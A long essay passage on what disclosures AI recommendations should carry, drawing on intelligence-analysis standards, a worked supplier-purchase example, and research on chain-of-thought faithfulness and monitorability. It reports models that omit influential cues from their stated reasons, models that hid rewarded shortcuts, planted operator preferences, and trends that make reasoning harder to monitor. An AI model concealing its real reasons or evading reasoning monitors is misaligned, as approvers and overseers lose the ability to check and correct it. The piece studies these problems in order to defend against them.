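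Some participants, chosen at random, read the probabilities as words and the rest as percentages. Each scenario had an optimistic, a neutral and a pessimistic version. In the neutral version of the rescue, analysts judged it "likely" (65%) that three American hostages were in a compound in Syria. If they were there, it was "very likely" (80%) that special forces could bring them out alive. There was an even chance that US soldiers would be hurt or killed, and it was "unlikely" (35%) that civilians would be. Participants then rated their support for the raid and for waiting for more information, each on a seven-point scale.

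The table shows how much support for action changed when participants saw percentages instead of words.

| Participants | Scenario | Change in support |
|---|---|---|
| 208 officials | All | −0.10 (not statistically significant) |
| 208 officials | Rescue, neutral version | −0.92 |
| 199 officials | Rescue, neutral version | −0.81 |
| 1,458 people online | All | −0.45 |
| 1,458 people online | Rescue, neutral version | −0.98 |

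Percentages did not consistently increase support for action in any scenario, so the fear that they lead to rash decisions looks misplaced. Among the 199 officials, average support for the rescue fell from 5.33 to 4.52, while support for waiting rose from 3.14 to 4.11. But among the 208 officials who saw all three scenarios, the overall change could have been due to chance, and only the neutral rescue showed a clear drop. That drop is more believable because it also appeared in the other group, but it concerns a single decision with middling odds.

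The researchers did not establish why numbers had this effect. Percentages may have let people combine the odds. Readers could multiply 65% by 80% and see that the raid had only a 52% chance of bringing the hostages home, but they couldn't do the same with "likely" and "very likely". The numbers may also have described a worse plan than readers of the words had in mind. The researchers took each percentage from the middle of the word's range on an official scale, so "unlikely" became 35%, but people typically read "unlikely" as about 16%. Readers of the words may therefore have imagined less than half the risk to civilians that the numbers gave. In that case, the numbers prevented a misreading rather than making people more careful in general.

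The experiment also cannot show that the more cautious officials made better decisions, because the raid was invented and had no outcome, and acting on incomplete information is sometimes right.

A real policymaker may also have decided before the report arrives. Before the invasion of Iraq, the one US intelligence official who had met Curveball raised doubts about him with the CIA. The deputy chief of its Iraq task force replied that "this war's going to happen regardless of what Curve Ball said", but agreed that they owed somebody a sentence or two of warning. Marcoci and colleagues recount the exchange in their 2018 paper as part of the argument that policymakers were more to blame than analysts. If the reply was right, no source descriptor would have changed the decision.

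### Do the standards make analysts more accurate?

Numbers may help readers but cause trouble for the people who produce them. In a second experiment, Friedman, Lerner and Zeckhauser asked the 208 officials to estimate probabilities for 35 questions on foreign affairs, such as whether Russia's economy had grown in 2014. Some answered in percentages and others chose from seven verbal terms. For the questions with known answers, the researchers calculated a Brier score, which is the squared difference between the stated probability and the truth (1 if the statement was true, 0 if false). Lower scores are better. Giving 90% to a true statement scores (1 − 0.9)² = 0.01, while giving 90% to a false one scores 0.81.

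Officials who used percentages scored 14% worse on average, and the gap ranged from 6% to 17% under other scoring methods. They did worse mainly because they gave more extreme answers, so their mistakes hurt their scores more. Among the more accurate half of the officials there was no significant difference, which suggests that practice could solve the problem. *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think* (Friedman, 2025), a larger study of 1,894 officials, found that two minutes of training significantly reduced overconfidence.

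Requiring analysts to consider alternatives may not make their analysis more accurate. The best-known method for doing so is the analysis of competing hypotheses. The analyst draws a table with the possible explanations along the top and the evidence down the side, then marks how consistent each piece of evidence is with each explanation. The analyst then chooses the explanation with the least evidence against it, ignoring the evidence for it. The method is supposed to prevent confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour evidence that supports what one already believes. But it can lead the analyst to reject an explanation with strong support from four pieces of evidence and one strong objection, and choose an explanation with no support and one mild objection.

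Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The "analysis of competing hypotheses" in intelligence analysis*, tested the method on 50 UK intelligence analysts, half of whom had just had half a day's training in it. The analysts had to work out which of four tribes a captured man belonged to. They knew each tribe's share of the population and how common 12 characteristics, such as speaking a certain language, were in each tribe. One tribe made up 45% of the population, but given all the information, a smaller tribe was the most probable answer, at 46%.

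Training changed how analysts worked. Sixty per cent of the trained group checked whether different assumptions would change their conclusion, compared with 4% of the others. Most of the trained group also listed signs that could later confirm or overturn their conclusion. Directive 203 encourages both habits. Yet 36% of the trained analysts chose the right tribe, compared with 33% of the untrained, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Only 12% of the trained group used the tribes' population shares, against 52% of the untrained, probably because the method includes no instructions for using them. With so few analysts, the study cannot rule out a modest benefit. Still, the method ought to have done well on a tidy problem with reliable evidence. Most of the trained analysts did not follow all its steps.

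None of these experiments tests whether reports that meet all nine standards are more accurate than reports that don't. Marcoci and colleagues found little research on this question in 2018 and did not test it. They quote the psychologists Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, who say the agencies have placed a "massive institutional bet" on the idea that following the right process produces accurate judgments. Thomas Fingar, who oversaw the directive's development, said that data on thousands of reports showed the agencies were "getting better", but it is unclear whether "better" means more accurate or only more compliant with the standards.

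### Can reviewers trace errors afterwards?

Defenders can reply that the standards are worth having even if they don't improve accuracy, because they make errors traceable. Robert Cardillo, a former senior ODNI official, wrote that the directive "holds analysts and managers accountable for results". If analysts record their sources, assumptions and estimates, a reviewer can later work out whether a mistaken judgment came from a bad source, a false assumption or poor reasoning. The reviewer can also use stated probabilities to tell error from bad luck. One failed 70% forecast proves little, but if only eight out of twenty such forecasts come true, the analyst is probably overconfident. Vague wording makes this check impossible, because the analyst can reinterpret it afterwards.

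A more modest defence of the standards is that they prevent the worst work. National Intelligence University (2024) reports that supporters of the standards and many of their critics see them as an improvement on what came before, one that raises "the collective floor, if not the shared ceiling".

The argument from traceability is good, but it depends on the written record showing how analysts really reached their conclusions. In Dhami and colleagues' experiment, nine of the 25 trained analysts gave a final conclusion that did not match their own table, while all 16 untrained analysts whose work the researchers could check were consistent. An investigator who relied on one of those nine tables could look for the mistake in the wrong place.

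This benefit also depends on someone carrying out the review. According to Friedman, most national security bureaucracies do not systematically collect the data they would need to find and correct biases in their officials' judgments, so much of the benefit remains theoretical.

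## Which disclosures should an AI recommendation carry?

In 2019, a group of experts from US government and industry turned the nine standards of Directive 203 into a checklist for AI systems, the Multisource AI Scorecard Table (MAST). According to *PADTHAI-MM* (2024), a paper on designing systems with the checklist, the experts worked in an exchange programme sponsored by the Department of Homeland Security (DHS).

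In *Multisource AI Scorecard Table for System Evaluation*, Blasch, Sung and Nguyen (2021) describe how an evaluator rates an AI system from 0 ("poor") to 3 ("excellent") on each standard, using criteria adapted from the form DHS uses to grade its human analysts. Their imaginary system sorts an intelligence analyst's documents into topics, gives each topic a title and writes a summary. It could earn "good" for separating information from judgment if it linked each summary to its source reports and came with documentation of its training data, model and assumptions. It would score badly for considering alternatives if it offered only one title or summary when the data were noisy or sparse enough to support others.

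The checklist rates a whole system, whereas Directive 203 applies to each report. An approver needs something closer to the directive that covers each recommendation, because even excellent documentation of training data doesn't show why a system is recommending one supplier over another.

### Do higher scores lead to better decisions?

In *Towards Trustworthy AI-Enabled Decision Support Systems*, Salehi, Ba and colleagues (2024) tested the checklist on two systems. They built one version of each to score high and another to score low.

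The first system, Facewise, compared the photo on a traveller's ID with one supposedly taken at the airport and gave a verdict on whether they showed the same person. The analysis covered 146 US airport security officers, half using a low-scoring version of the system and half using a high-scoring one. Officers gave their own judgment before seeing the system's verdict. The low-scoring version showed only the verdict and the ID's expiry date. The high-scoring version added a certainty score, a warning when uncertainty was high, details of the training images, and an alert for expired or altered IDs.

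The second system, READIT, grouped and summarised news reports. Twenty-three DHS intelligence analysts used it to find a terrorist plot in a fictional city, among documents that included false leads, and then wrote a 250-word report. The high-scoring version let analysts open the original documents and read how the system had grouped them, while the low-scoring version showed only summaries.

Participants rated their version on the nine standards, for a total between 9 and 36, and filled in two questionnaires about trust. The table gives the average results, using only the first questionnaire for trust.

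| System | Measure | High-scoring version | Low-scoring version | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facewise | Checklist total | 26.5 | 21.0 | Yes |
| Facewise | Trust | 4.62 | 4.18 | Yes |
| Facewise | Correct decisions | 77% | 75% | No |
| Facewise | Response time | 13.3 seconds | 11.3 seconds | Yes |
| READIT | Checklist total | 27.8 | 19.9 | Yes |
| READIT | Trust | 5.11 | 4.42 | No |
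| READIT | Report score, out of 5 | 2.82 | 3.33 | No |

On the second questionnaire, overall trust did not differ significantly for either system. The extra features raised the checklist scores and, on one measure, officers' trust in Facewise, but there is no clear sign that they improved anyone's work. The READIT test had only 23 analysts, so it could easily have missed a real benefit or harm.

Trusting a system is also different from catching its errors. The face-matching algorithm had been right only about 56% of the time on a set of difficult photos, and the researchers chose difficult pairs for at least half of the test. An officer who trusts the system more on those pairs may be more likely to accept its mistakes. Salehi and colleagues did not check whether trust matched the system's accuracy. They reported overall accuracy, which does not separate wrongly accepted matches from wrongly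 rejected ones.

The way the designers met the standards may help explain the results. For uncertainty, Facewise showed its certainty score. For accuracy, it showed the same score and the system's results on its training data. For alternatives, it showed the probabilities that the faces were similar or dissimilar, which the designers had derived from the certainty score. The disclosures for all three standards therefore relied largely on one number. For the standard on separating results from the underlying data, the designers added the alert for expired or altered IDs, which is useful but has little to do with that standard. Officers still gave the high-scoring version 3.19 out of 4 on it, against 2.15 for the other, so a system can evidently do well on the checklist while giving an approver little to check.

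### What do intelligence agencies require of AI?

McMahon (2024), a senior US intelligence analyst, makes the requirements of two of the standards, on assumptions and alternatives, more concrete in *Analytic Tradecraft Standards in an Age of AI* by asking what a generative AI tool would have to do to meet them. McMahon ran no tests and thinks tools "may well" be able to meet both, so the paper does not show which standards AI fails.

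Suppose a surveillance team reports that a suspected spy drove through stop lights, went the wrong way down a one-way street and pulled over. An AI summary that describes the driving only as "evasive" replaces the facts with an interpretation. McMahon would have the tool list what the team saw, then present evasion as a possible explanation and cite a source on how people behave when they try to escape surveillance. If a later report showed that someone else was driving, the tool would have to revise its conclusion. It would also have to explain whether each alternative was less persuasive because of its evidence, assumptions or analysis.

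McMahon also proposes amending Directive 203 so that analysts who use generative AI must still rely on their own judgment and be able to explain their reasoning, evidence and confidence.

ODNI's *ICD 505, Artificial Intelligence* (2025) sets the agencies' rules for AI. Agencies must tell recipients when AI produced or substantially influenced the data they receive, for example with a watermark, unless security or operational reasons prevent it. Staff must be able to review, challenge and reject or replace an AI recommendation when appropriate. Where relevant, agencies must design their AI so that analysts can follow Directives 203 and 206. They must also keep outputs traceable to the underlying data as far as practicable.

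The power to reject a recommendation matters, but a watermark does little to help someone use that power well. It shows that AI was involved, but not whether the AI relied on a bad source or a doubtful assumption. The traceability rule is more useful, if the person deciding can trace the recommendation back to its sources and assumptions.

Directive 505's future is uncertain. It builds on a memorandum that President Biden issued in October 2024, which President Trump has since rescinded, according to Crowell & Moring's *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*. ExecutiveGov reports that the new policy also replaces "associated guidance". ODNI still lists Directive 505 among its directives, but Defense One's *ODNI is building a framework to boost spy agencies’ AI adoption* (2026) describes new standards in preparation.

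*AI and Strategic Decision-Making* (Hughes, Carter and colleagues, 2024), a report from the Centre for Emerging Technology and Security (CETaS) at Britain's Alan Turing Institute, looks at what senior officials want to know. It draws on interviews and focus groups with 30 people, and on an exercise in which 16 senior officials discussed an invented threat to an election using made-up results from an AI classifier. The officials examined these results much more closely than they usually examine other intelligence. They trusted AI more to detect that something had happened than to explain why. Those with technical knowledge led the discussion, and one of the others said, "I just didn't feel confident enough to make a decision."

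The CETaS report recommends giving everyone a plain-language assessment and making technical details available on request. Analysts would reduce the technical measures to two, the model's accuracy and its consistency over time, and combine these into one rating of "statistical confidence". They would then use that rating when making the usual statements of likelihood and confidence. Participants generally thought that the final report would usually need to disclose only that analysts had used AI.

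This arrangement depends on a trained analyst who has examined the technical details and takes responsibility for the conclusions. Many AI recommendations go straight to the approver. A single rating would then be a poor substitute for the details, because it could be low for several reasons and the approver would not know which to investigate.

### An invented purchase

Suppose a factory needs a year's supply of a component. Supplier A charges $1.00 million and has a 4% chance of failing to deliver. Supplier B charges $1.10 million and has a 1% chance. A failure would cost the factory $5 million. The purchasing manager asks an AI assistant which supplier to use.

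The assistant calculates the expected cost, which is the price plus the chance of a failure multiplied by its cost:

- Supplier A: $1.00 million + 0.04 × $5 million = $1.20 million
- Supplier B: $1.10 million + 0.01 × $5 million = $1.15 million

It recommends Supplier B, but the advantage is small. B charges $100,000 more, so it is the better choice only if its greater reliability is worth more than that. If *p*<sub>A</sub> and *p*<sub>B</sub> are the chances of failure and *L* is the cost of a failure in millions, B has the lower expected cost when

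(*p*<sub>A</sub> − *p*<sub>B</sub>) × *L* > 0.10.

If the chances of failure stay at 4% and 1%, the advice reverses when a failure costs less than $0.10 million ÷ 0.03, or about $3.33 million. If the cost of a failure stays at $5 million, the advice reverses when A's chance of failure is below 0.01 + ($0.10 million ÷ $5 million), or 3%.

The table shows a bare disclosure next to a full one.

| Element | Bare disclosure | Full disclosure |
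|---|---|---|
| Recommendation | Choose Supplier B, which offers better value. | Choose Supplier B. Its expected cost is $1.15 million, against $1.20 million for Supplier A. |
| Sources and their quality | Not stated | Prices come from signed quotes. Failure rates come from a trade database of customer reports that nobody has verified. |
| Likelihood | Not stated | The chance of a failure this year is 4% for A and 1% for B. |
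| Confidence | High | Low. A had two failures in 50 contracts and B had one in 100. |
| Key assumption | Not stated | A failure would stop production for ten days, at $500,000 a day. |
| Alternatives rejected | Not stated | Supplier A, because its greater risk outweighs its lower price. The assistant compared no other options. |
| Value weighting | Not stated | Lowest expected cost, with no extra weight on avoiding a large loss. |
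| Missing information | Not stated | How much spare stock the factory holds. |
| What would reverse the advice | Not stated | With the other figures unchanged, a failure cost below $3.33 million or a failure chance for A below 3%. |
| Operating instructions | Not stated | Minimise expected cost. The operator has set no preference between suppliers. |
| Operator's interests | Not stated | The operator earns a 2% commission from B ($22,000) and nothing from A. |
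| Model version | Not stated | Version 3.1, which the operator installed on 2 November. |
| What the assistant did not read | Not stated | The delivery terms in either contract. |

Both disclosures recommend the same supplier, and the bare one contains no false statement about price or risk. But its "high" confidence has no support, and the manager could do little with it except agree or start over.

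### Sources and missing information

If the recommendation lists its sources, the manager can open the quotes, check the prices and look up the two failures. This mainly exposes errors, including sources that the system made up. *Agentic and Generative AI for Open-Source Intelligence and Cyber Investigations* (2026), a survey of research on intelligence from public sources, found only one measurement of how often such systems make things up, which was 4%. A single measurement is too little evidence to justify skipping the check.

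Disclosing sources can also reveal a planted preference. If the assistant disclosed that B's reliability figure came from B's own brochure, the manager would have reason to doubt the figure even if the assistant had copied it correctly.

A list of source names is not enough, because AI systems don't reliably discount bad sources. In *Trust, but Don't Verify* (2026), researchers gave models a discussion in which four sources disagreed and one supported its claim with an impossibly precise statistic. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier Anthropic model, changed its estimate as much in response to fabricated figures as to valid ones, even though it detected the fabrication every time when it examined the claim in isolation. A system may be able to recognise a bad source and still rely on it. That is a reason to check the quality of each source separately and show the approver the result.

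*From Sandbox to Enforcement* (2026) describes one way to label the quality of evidence, in a system that analyses malicious software. The system marks a file's digital fingerprint "corroborated" if an outside database confirms it, and marks network addresses from a single source "observed". Only 48 of 489 pieces of evidence qualified for automatic enforcement. In the supplier case, a failure that appears in both a court record and the trade database would deserve more weight than one customer's complaint.

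An AI recommendation should link each claim to the evidence for it. *Split the Labor* (2026) describes a business system that records why sales deals succeed or fail. The system marks every entry that AI wrote and links each assertion to its sources, so an employee can dispute a specific inference instead of a score. The developers had not studied whether anyone used the links.

An AI recommendation should also date the web pages it cites, because the text may change before an approver follows the link. If a page is undated, the recommendation should record when the page was opened, as analysts do under ODNI's *ICD 206*.

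Missing information is worth listing because the approver may have it. The assistant doesn't know how much spare stock the factory holds, but the manager can find out with a phone call. Listing the gap also reveals a hidden assumption, since the assistant had to assume something about the stock to estimate the cost of a failure. If the missing fact could change the decision and is easy to get, the manager can wait for it before signing.

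### Likelihood and confidence

The manager can find errors in a stated likelihood by comparing it with the factory's own records and redoing the calculation. Over many purchases, the company can also check whether suppliers given a 4% chance of failure fail about one time in 25.

Disclosing confidence shows the manager how uncertain the percentages are. A's 4% comes from two failures in 50 contracts. If one of those turned out to be an order that the customer had cancelled, A's rate would fall to 2% and its expected cost to $1.10 million, making A the better choice. The recommendation depends on whether a single database entry is correct, and the manager could not tell this from "4%".

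Software often labels a kind of likelihood as confidence. Facewise's score, for example, reflected how far a pair of photos was from the dividing line between "same" and "different". It did not reflect how much relevant evidence the system had or how good that evidence was. An AI recommendation should give the likelihood as a number and the confidence as a short explanation. The two should be in separate sentences, as Directive 203 requires.

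### Assumptions and reversal conditions

Stating a key assumption lets the approver compare it with what they know. The assistant assumed a ten-day shutdown. If the manager learns that spare stock would keep the factory running for four of those days, a failure would cost $3 million, and A would be the better choice. This disclosure is meant to expose unstated assumptions, such as those behind what Vardi and Sedoc call conditional warrant.

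The reversal condition makes the assumption much easier to use. The manager may not know whether a shutdown would cost $5 million or $7 million, but B is the better choice in both cases. The manager only has to judge whether the cost could be below $3.33 million, which is a little under seven days of lost production. An approver can often make that kind of judgment without being able to estimate the cost precisely.

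Reversal conditions can mislead an approver who considers them one at a time. If a failure costs $4 million and A's chance of failure is 3.5%, both suppliers have an expected cost of $1.14 million. Neither figure has crossed its own threshold, but together they eliminate B's advantage. For a decision as simple as this one, the assistant should let the manager change several figures at once and see the result.

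Many recommendations are not calculated from a formula. An assistant that recommends one job applicant over another can still state what would change its advice, such as a weaker reference or a different view of how much experience matters. The approver would find these claims harder to verify, however.

### Alternatives and values

A list of rejected alternatives lets the approver check whether the comparison was fair and whether an obvious option is missing. In the example, the assistant compared only A and B. The manager might think of buying from A and spending $40,000 on extra stock. If the stock reduced the cost of a failure to $2 million, the expected cost would be $1.00 million + $0.04 million + 0.04 × $2 million, or $1.12 million, which is lower than for either option the assistant considered.

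The omission could be an honest oversight, in which case the disclosure has exposed an unstated assumption that the choice was only about suppliers. It could also come from a bias towards B, since a system can favour B without misstating anything about A by leaving out the option that would beat B. The reason given for each rejection lets the approver check whether the system held every option to the same standard. If it accepted B's reliability on the basis of 100 contracts, it should not reject a third supplier with 120 contracts for having "too little history".

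Value weightings are an addition to the intelligence standards in Directive 203, which has no rule about them because intelligence analysts do not recommend policies and so have less need to say how much one goal should count against another. An AI that recommends a decision has to weigh goals against each other. In the example, it treats a 4% chance of losing $5 million as equivalent to a certain loss of $200,000. A large company might accept that, but a company that would go bankrupt if it lost $5 million should probably pay extra for B, even if A has a slightly lower expected cost.

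The manager can use the weighting to check whether the recommendation reflects the company's priorities. An odd weighting, such as heavy weight on a feature that only B offers, could also reveal a planted preference. Users seem to want this information. In the survey reported in *Human and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), respondents gave a median rating of 5 to explanations of the criteria behind a result, and 4 to a percentage showing how well the result applied to them.

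### What can a human analyst leave out?

A policymaker who reads an intelligence report knows roughly who wrote it, who employs them and what rules they follow. The manager who receives an AI recommendation may know none of this about the assistant, so the assistant needs to disclose four more things.

**Operating instructions.** An operator can change how an assistant behaves with a few sentences that the approver never sees. Even innocent wording may affect the recommendation. *Intelligence Without Integrity* (2026) argues that the most capable models may reach less stable conclusions when someone reasonably reframes the analysis. Disclosing the instructions could reveal a planted preference or an unstated assumption about the task.

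Suppose the operator had secretly told the assistant to choose B unless it cost over 5% more than A. The recommendation and every figure in the calculation would be the same, but the assistant would now switch to A only if a failure cost less than about $1.56 million. If a manager entered a failure cost of $3 million, A would cost $1.12 million and B $1.13 million, so the manager would expect the assistant to recommend A. If it still recommended B, the manager would know that something other than expected cost was influencing it. An approver can run this test without seeing the instructions, though it would not show whether the cause was an instruction or a bug.

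**Operator's interests.** Disclosing a commission helps the approver see where to look more carefully, though a commission doesn't prove that the advice is biased. Interests can also come from inside the approver's own organisation. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) describes a test in which AI models advise a company on whether to buy a $75,000 mixing machine. The researchers score whether a model points out that the chief executive's pay creates a conflict of interest in the decision. An approver lower in the company might not know how that pay is calculated, and so could not allow for the conflict unless someone disclosed it.

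**Model version.** The approver can use the version to judge whether past experience with the assistant still applies. A manager who has found its advice reliable for a year should be more careful if the operator replaced the model last week. An unchanged model can also become less reliable as the world changes. Hughes and colleagues cite research in which machine-learning models became less accurate over time in 91% of cases. An investigator can also use the version to rerun the recommendation on the same model and connect it with known faults, although the version alone cannot expose a hidden consideration.

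**An AI recommendation should disclose what the system did not read.** An AI may have read only the first pages of a contract or the top results of a search, so readers should not assume, as they usually can with a specialist, that it has read the main documents in the field. Martin's *AI and Expertise* describes intelligence work as a task in which decision-makers delegate both gathering information and making sense of it. Many AI recommendations also involve delegating both, so someone who checks only the reasoning will miss a failure in gathering the information.

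This element can expose errors and unstated assumptions. If the assistant did not read the delivery terms, it could not know whether A must pay compensation that would lower the cost of a missed delivery. It can also help guard against deliberate manipulation. *Language-model agents' beliefs can be manipulated via truthful evidence in open channel* (2026) examines how someone can mislead AI agents by choosing which true information they see. Checking each cited source would not catch this, because every source would be accurate.

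The selection need not be deliberate. Edmondson argues in *Judgment Under Tempo* that intelligence analysts must now account for the selection effects of their digital tools. Hughes and colleagues warn that AI can keep searching the same body of material and ignore the rest. A system cannot list everything it has not read, but it can list the documents it found but did not open, the pages it skipped, and the databases it could not access.

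The operator's software can record the instructions, the model version and the files opened, so the approver does not have to depend on the AI's own account. The approver cannot rely on an AI with a concealed aim to reveal it, but might at least see from this record that the AI opened a file unrelated to the task or ignored one it should have read. A better disclosure form cannot settle whether the reasons an AI gives are its real ones.

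A manager who approves dozens of orders a day will not read thirteen lines about each one. CETaS's idea of layers is useful, provided that the first layer contains what the approver needs to decide whether to read further. For this purchase, the first layer could be: "Choose Supplier B, unless a failure would cost less than $3.33 million or A's chance of failure is below 3%. We have little evidence on A's failures. We earn a commission from B." A manager who is sure that a shutdown would cost more than $3.33 million could skip the details of that estimate and go straight to A's two reported failures.

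## Are the reasons an AI gives the ones that produced its recommendation?

Suppose the purchasing assistant explains its choice of Supplier B by citing the two failure rates and the cost of a shutdown. The figures are correct and they favour B. But an instruction to prefer B could also have produced the recommendation, and the assistant might then have given the manager the same explanation.

A faithful explanation names the factors that produced the output, while a plausible one only has to make sense to its reader. Language models learn to write text that fits what came before it, so a model that has recommended Supplier B can write a sensible case for Supplier B whatever led to the recommendation. Nothing in that training guarantees that the reasons it gives match the computation that produced the recommendation. People have a similar problem, as with the trained intelligence analysts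 whose conclusions did not match their own tables.

An unfaithful explanation can still contain a good argument, and a manager who checks the figures may be right to approve B because of them. But if the instruction was the real reason, the assistant may have passed over a better third supplier, and it may keep recommending B after B's reliability gets worse, and the manager couldn't tell either from the explanation.

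### Final explanations and written reasoning

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, in a text called a chain of thought. Each step becomes part of the input for the next, so the text can affect the answer. The model then writes a final explanation for the user, which can justify the recommendation without having helped produce it.

Written reasoning is therefore the better evidence, but a model also does some of its reasoning without writing it down. Researchers can test how much the written text affects the answer by changing the text. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes experiments in which Lanham and colleagues cut short the reasoning of Claude models, added mistakes to it or reworded it. If an answer stays the same despite a mistake in a step it supposedly depends on, that step probably had little effect on it. The effect of the text on the answer varied substantially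 from task to task.

Approvers often can't see the model's reasoning. *Beyond Training* (2026) compares what the main vendors promised in their documentation in May 2026. OpenAI gave users summaries and withheld the full text. Anthropic could supply the full text or a summary, but some of its models omitted both by default. A summary may leave out something that would have worried the approver.

Even the full text can be unclear, incomplete or unfaithful. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes measuring its legibility (whether a person can follow it) and its coverage (whether it contains all the reasoning the model needed for its output). Neither measures faithfulness, which is whether the stated reasons produced the output. The assistant's calculation for Supplier B is easy to follow and seems complete, but it would look the same if an instruction had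 settled the choice.

### How researchers test faithfulness

Researchers usually don't know a model's true reasons, so they add a known influence to the prompt and check whether the model's written reasoning mentions it. Turpin and colleagues introduced this approach in 2023. According to Young, they added biasing features, such as an answer suggested by a supposed expert, and found that these changed models' answers without appearing in the written reasoning.

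A typical test has four steps:

1. Ask the model a question and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a cue that points to a particular wrong answer.
3. Keep only the cases in which the model switched to that wrong answer.
4. Count how many explanations in those cases acknowledge the cue.

Suppose researchers do this with 100 questions. The model keeps its original answer on 65, switches to the cue's answer on 30, and switches to some other answer on five. In 21 of the 30 cases where it followed the cue, the explanation says so. The faithfulness rate is

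21 ÷ 30 = 70%.

The other 70 cases don't count, because there is no sign in them that the cue had the intended effect.

An approver should also care about how often cues change the answer. In this example, nine of the 100 answers changed because of a cue that the explanation left out. A second model might follow the cue only ten times and disclose it in five of those cases. Its faithfulness rate would be worse, at 50%, but only five of its answers would have a hidden cause.

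The test wrongly marks an explanation as unfaithful if the model switched answers by chance, because there was no influence to disclose. It also misses cues that strengthen an answer the model would have given anyway. The planted cues it uses are easy to name, but a preference the model acquired in training may not correspond to any sentence in the prompt.

### How often do explanations mention the cue?

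The best-known results come from Anthropic's *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), which tested two models with six kinds of cue. As Young reports, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's written reasoning acknowledged the cue in only 25% of the cases where the cue changed the answer, and DeepSeek-R1's did so in 39%. The researchers also rewarded models in training for using such shortcuts, and the models used them more but disclosed this less than 2% of the time.

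Young repeated the test in 2026 on 12 open-weight models, which answered 498 multiple-choice questions with and without cues, for a total of 41,832 runs. In 10,276 cases, excluding a test that only reordered the options, the model switched to the wrong option the cue pointed to. Claude Sonnet 4, another AI model, judged that the written reasoning acknowledged the cue in 69.7% of these cases. The rate for individual models ranged from 39.7% to 89.9%, and larger models did not consistently acknowledge cues more often.

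This rate is much higher than the 2025 figures, but it does not show that models have become more honest. DeepSeek-R1, which was in both studies, went from 39% to 74.8%. Young suggests that the newer cues were more explicit, the model may have changed, and the judge used a broader definition of acknowledgement. The results also depend on how acknowledgements are counted. A method that first searched for keywords, then gave unclear cases to three AI judges, put the overall rate at 82.6%.

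The kind of cue made a large difference:

| What the cue told the model | Share of influenced answers whose reasoning acknowledged it |
|---|---|
| It had chosen this answer in an earlier conversation | 35.5% |
| A Stanford professor believed this was the answer | 53.9% |
| Data attached to the question gave this as the answer | 69.9% |
| The automated grader expected this answer | 77.7% |
| Someone had obtained this answer without authorisation | 79.4% |

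The two cues with the lowest rates are the most likely to occur in ordinary office work. A manager may mention that the finance director likes Supplier B, or ask an assistant that recommended B last month to look at the question again. Either could affect the new recommendation without appearing in its stated reasons. The manager could then mistake the recommendation for independent support of the director's opinion, when that opinion may have influenced it.

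Explanations may also leave out cues that lead to the right answer. Young cites an experiment by Cornish and Rogers in which DeepSeek-R1 reported 94.6% of harmful hints on logic puzzles, but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. An approver would want to know about both, since a system that got the right answer from a hint may fail when no hint is available.

Young also used a rough keyword search to compare the written reasoning with the final answers. On average, about 87.5% of the reasoning texts mentioned the cue, but only about 28.6% of the final answers did.

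| Model | Written reasoning mentions the cue | Final answer mentions the cue |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-27B | 99.3% | 79.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 95.5% | 72.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 97.8% | 5.3% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 93.0% | 0.0% |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 59.5% | 29.8% |

DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale and GPT-OSS-120B had the most faithful reasoning of all 12 models according to the AI judge, yet their final answers almost never mentioned the cue. Young calls this suppression. That may be too strong, because the prompt told the models to select exactly one answer, and a short reply can omit the cue because it omits nearly everything. Models that have to give reasons for a recommendation might mention the cue more often. Still, the gap is a reason not to assume that a final explanation summarizes the reasoning behind it.

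### Is written reasoning becoming less informative?

Written reasoning can be useful without being perfectly faithful. If it mentions the commission in most of the cases where the commission mattered, a reader will catch most of those cases. Researchers call this broader property monitorability. The *Technical primer* (2026) from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) defines it as how well people can tell, from a system's actions, outputs and other available evidence, what the system is doing and whether it is working as intended.

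In November 2026, OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* examined how developers' choices in building a model affect the monitorability of its written reasoning. Wang and colleagues measured monitorability indirectly, using how well a model solves problems without writing out its reasoning and how well it can control what that reasoning contains. A model that can solve problems without written reasoning has less need to write its reasons down, and one that can control its written reasoning could leave out an incriminating step.

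Wang and colleagues found that models got better at working without written reasoning as their perplexity fell. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts text, and developers try to reduce it in pretraining, the early stage in which a model learns from a huge body of text. Some changes to the models' architecture also made them better at working without written reasoning. Reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for successful outputs, could increase control over the written reasoning, as could training on text that other models wrote. The researchers conclude that models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they become more intelligent.

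They also call their two measures imperfect, with good reason. A model that can solve a problem without writing out its reasoning may still write it out, and a model that can hide a step may never do so. But the trend makes earlier reassurance look less secure. In March 2026, OpenAI reported that models were surprisingly bad at controlling their written reasoning, and became worse at it with more training after pretraining. The November study found that some of that later training can increase this control.

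*How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the British government's AISI, reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning. An approver therefore can't assume that a recommendation on a hard problem will come with a record of the reasoning behind it.

*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) warns that training a model directly on its written reasoning may make that reasoning less faithful. Even training that rewards only good-looking final answers may affect the reasoning, because the same parts of the model can produce both. So a developer who rewarded an assistant for explanations that approvers liked might get more approvals but less informative explanations.

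Training can also help. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes training models to keep as much information as possible about the final output in their written reasoning. This substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, for example because earlier training had rewarded brevity, and made other models' behaviour easier to predict on three safety tests. However, reasoning that helps a reader predict an output does not necessarily reveal what caused it. The assistant's reasoning might make it obvious that it will recommend B without mentioning the commission.

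Approvers can't measure any of this themselves, so developers would have to publish it. *Hillclimbing perplexity is bad for chain-of-thought monitorability* (draganover, 2026) calls on all leading AI companies to publish how their models' perplexity relates to what those models can do without written reasoning, as OpenAI has done. An organisation could use figures like these to judge how far to trust a model's reasoning before asking its staff to approve the model's recommendations.

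### Changing one input and running the system again

A counterfactual rerun tests a stated reason without relying on the system's account of itself. The tester changes one input, keeps the rest the same and checks whether the recommendation changes. If the assistant says it chose supplier B for its lower failure rate, the manager can rerun the comparison with the same failure rate for both suppliers. B would then cost more and have no advantage, so the recommendation should switch to A. If it doesn't, the lower failure rate was not the deciding reason.

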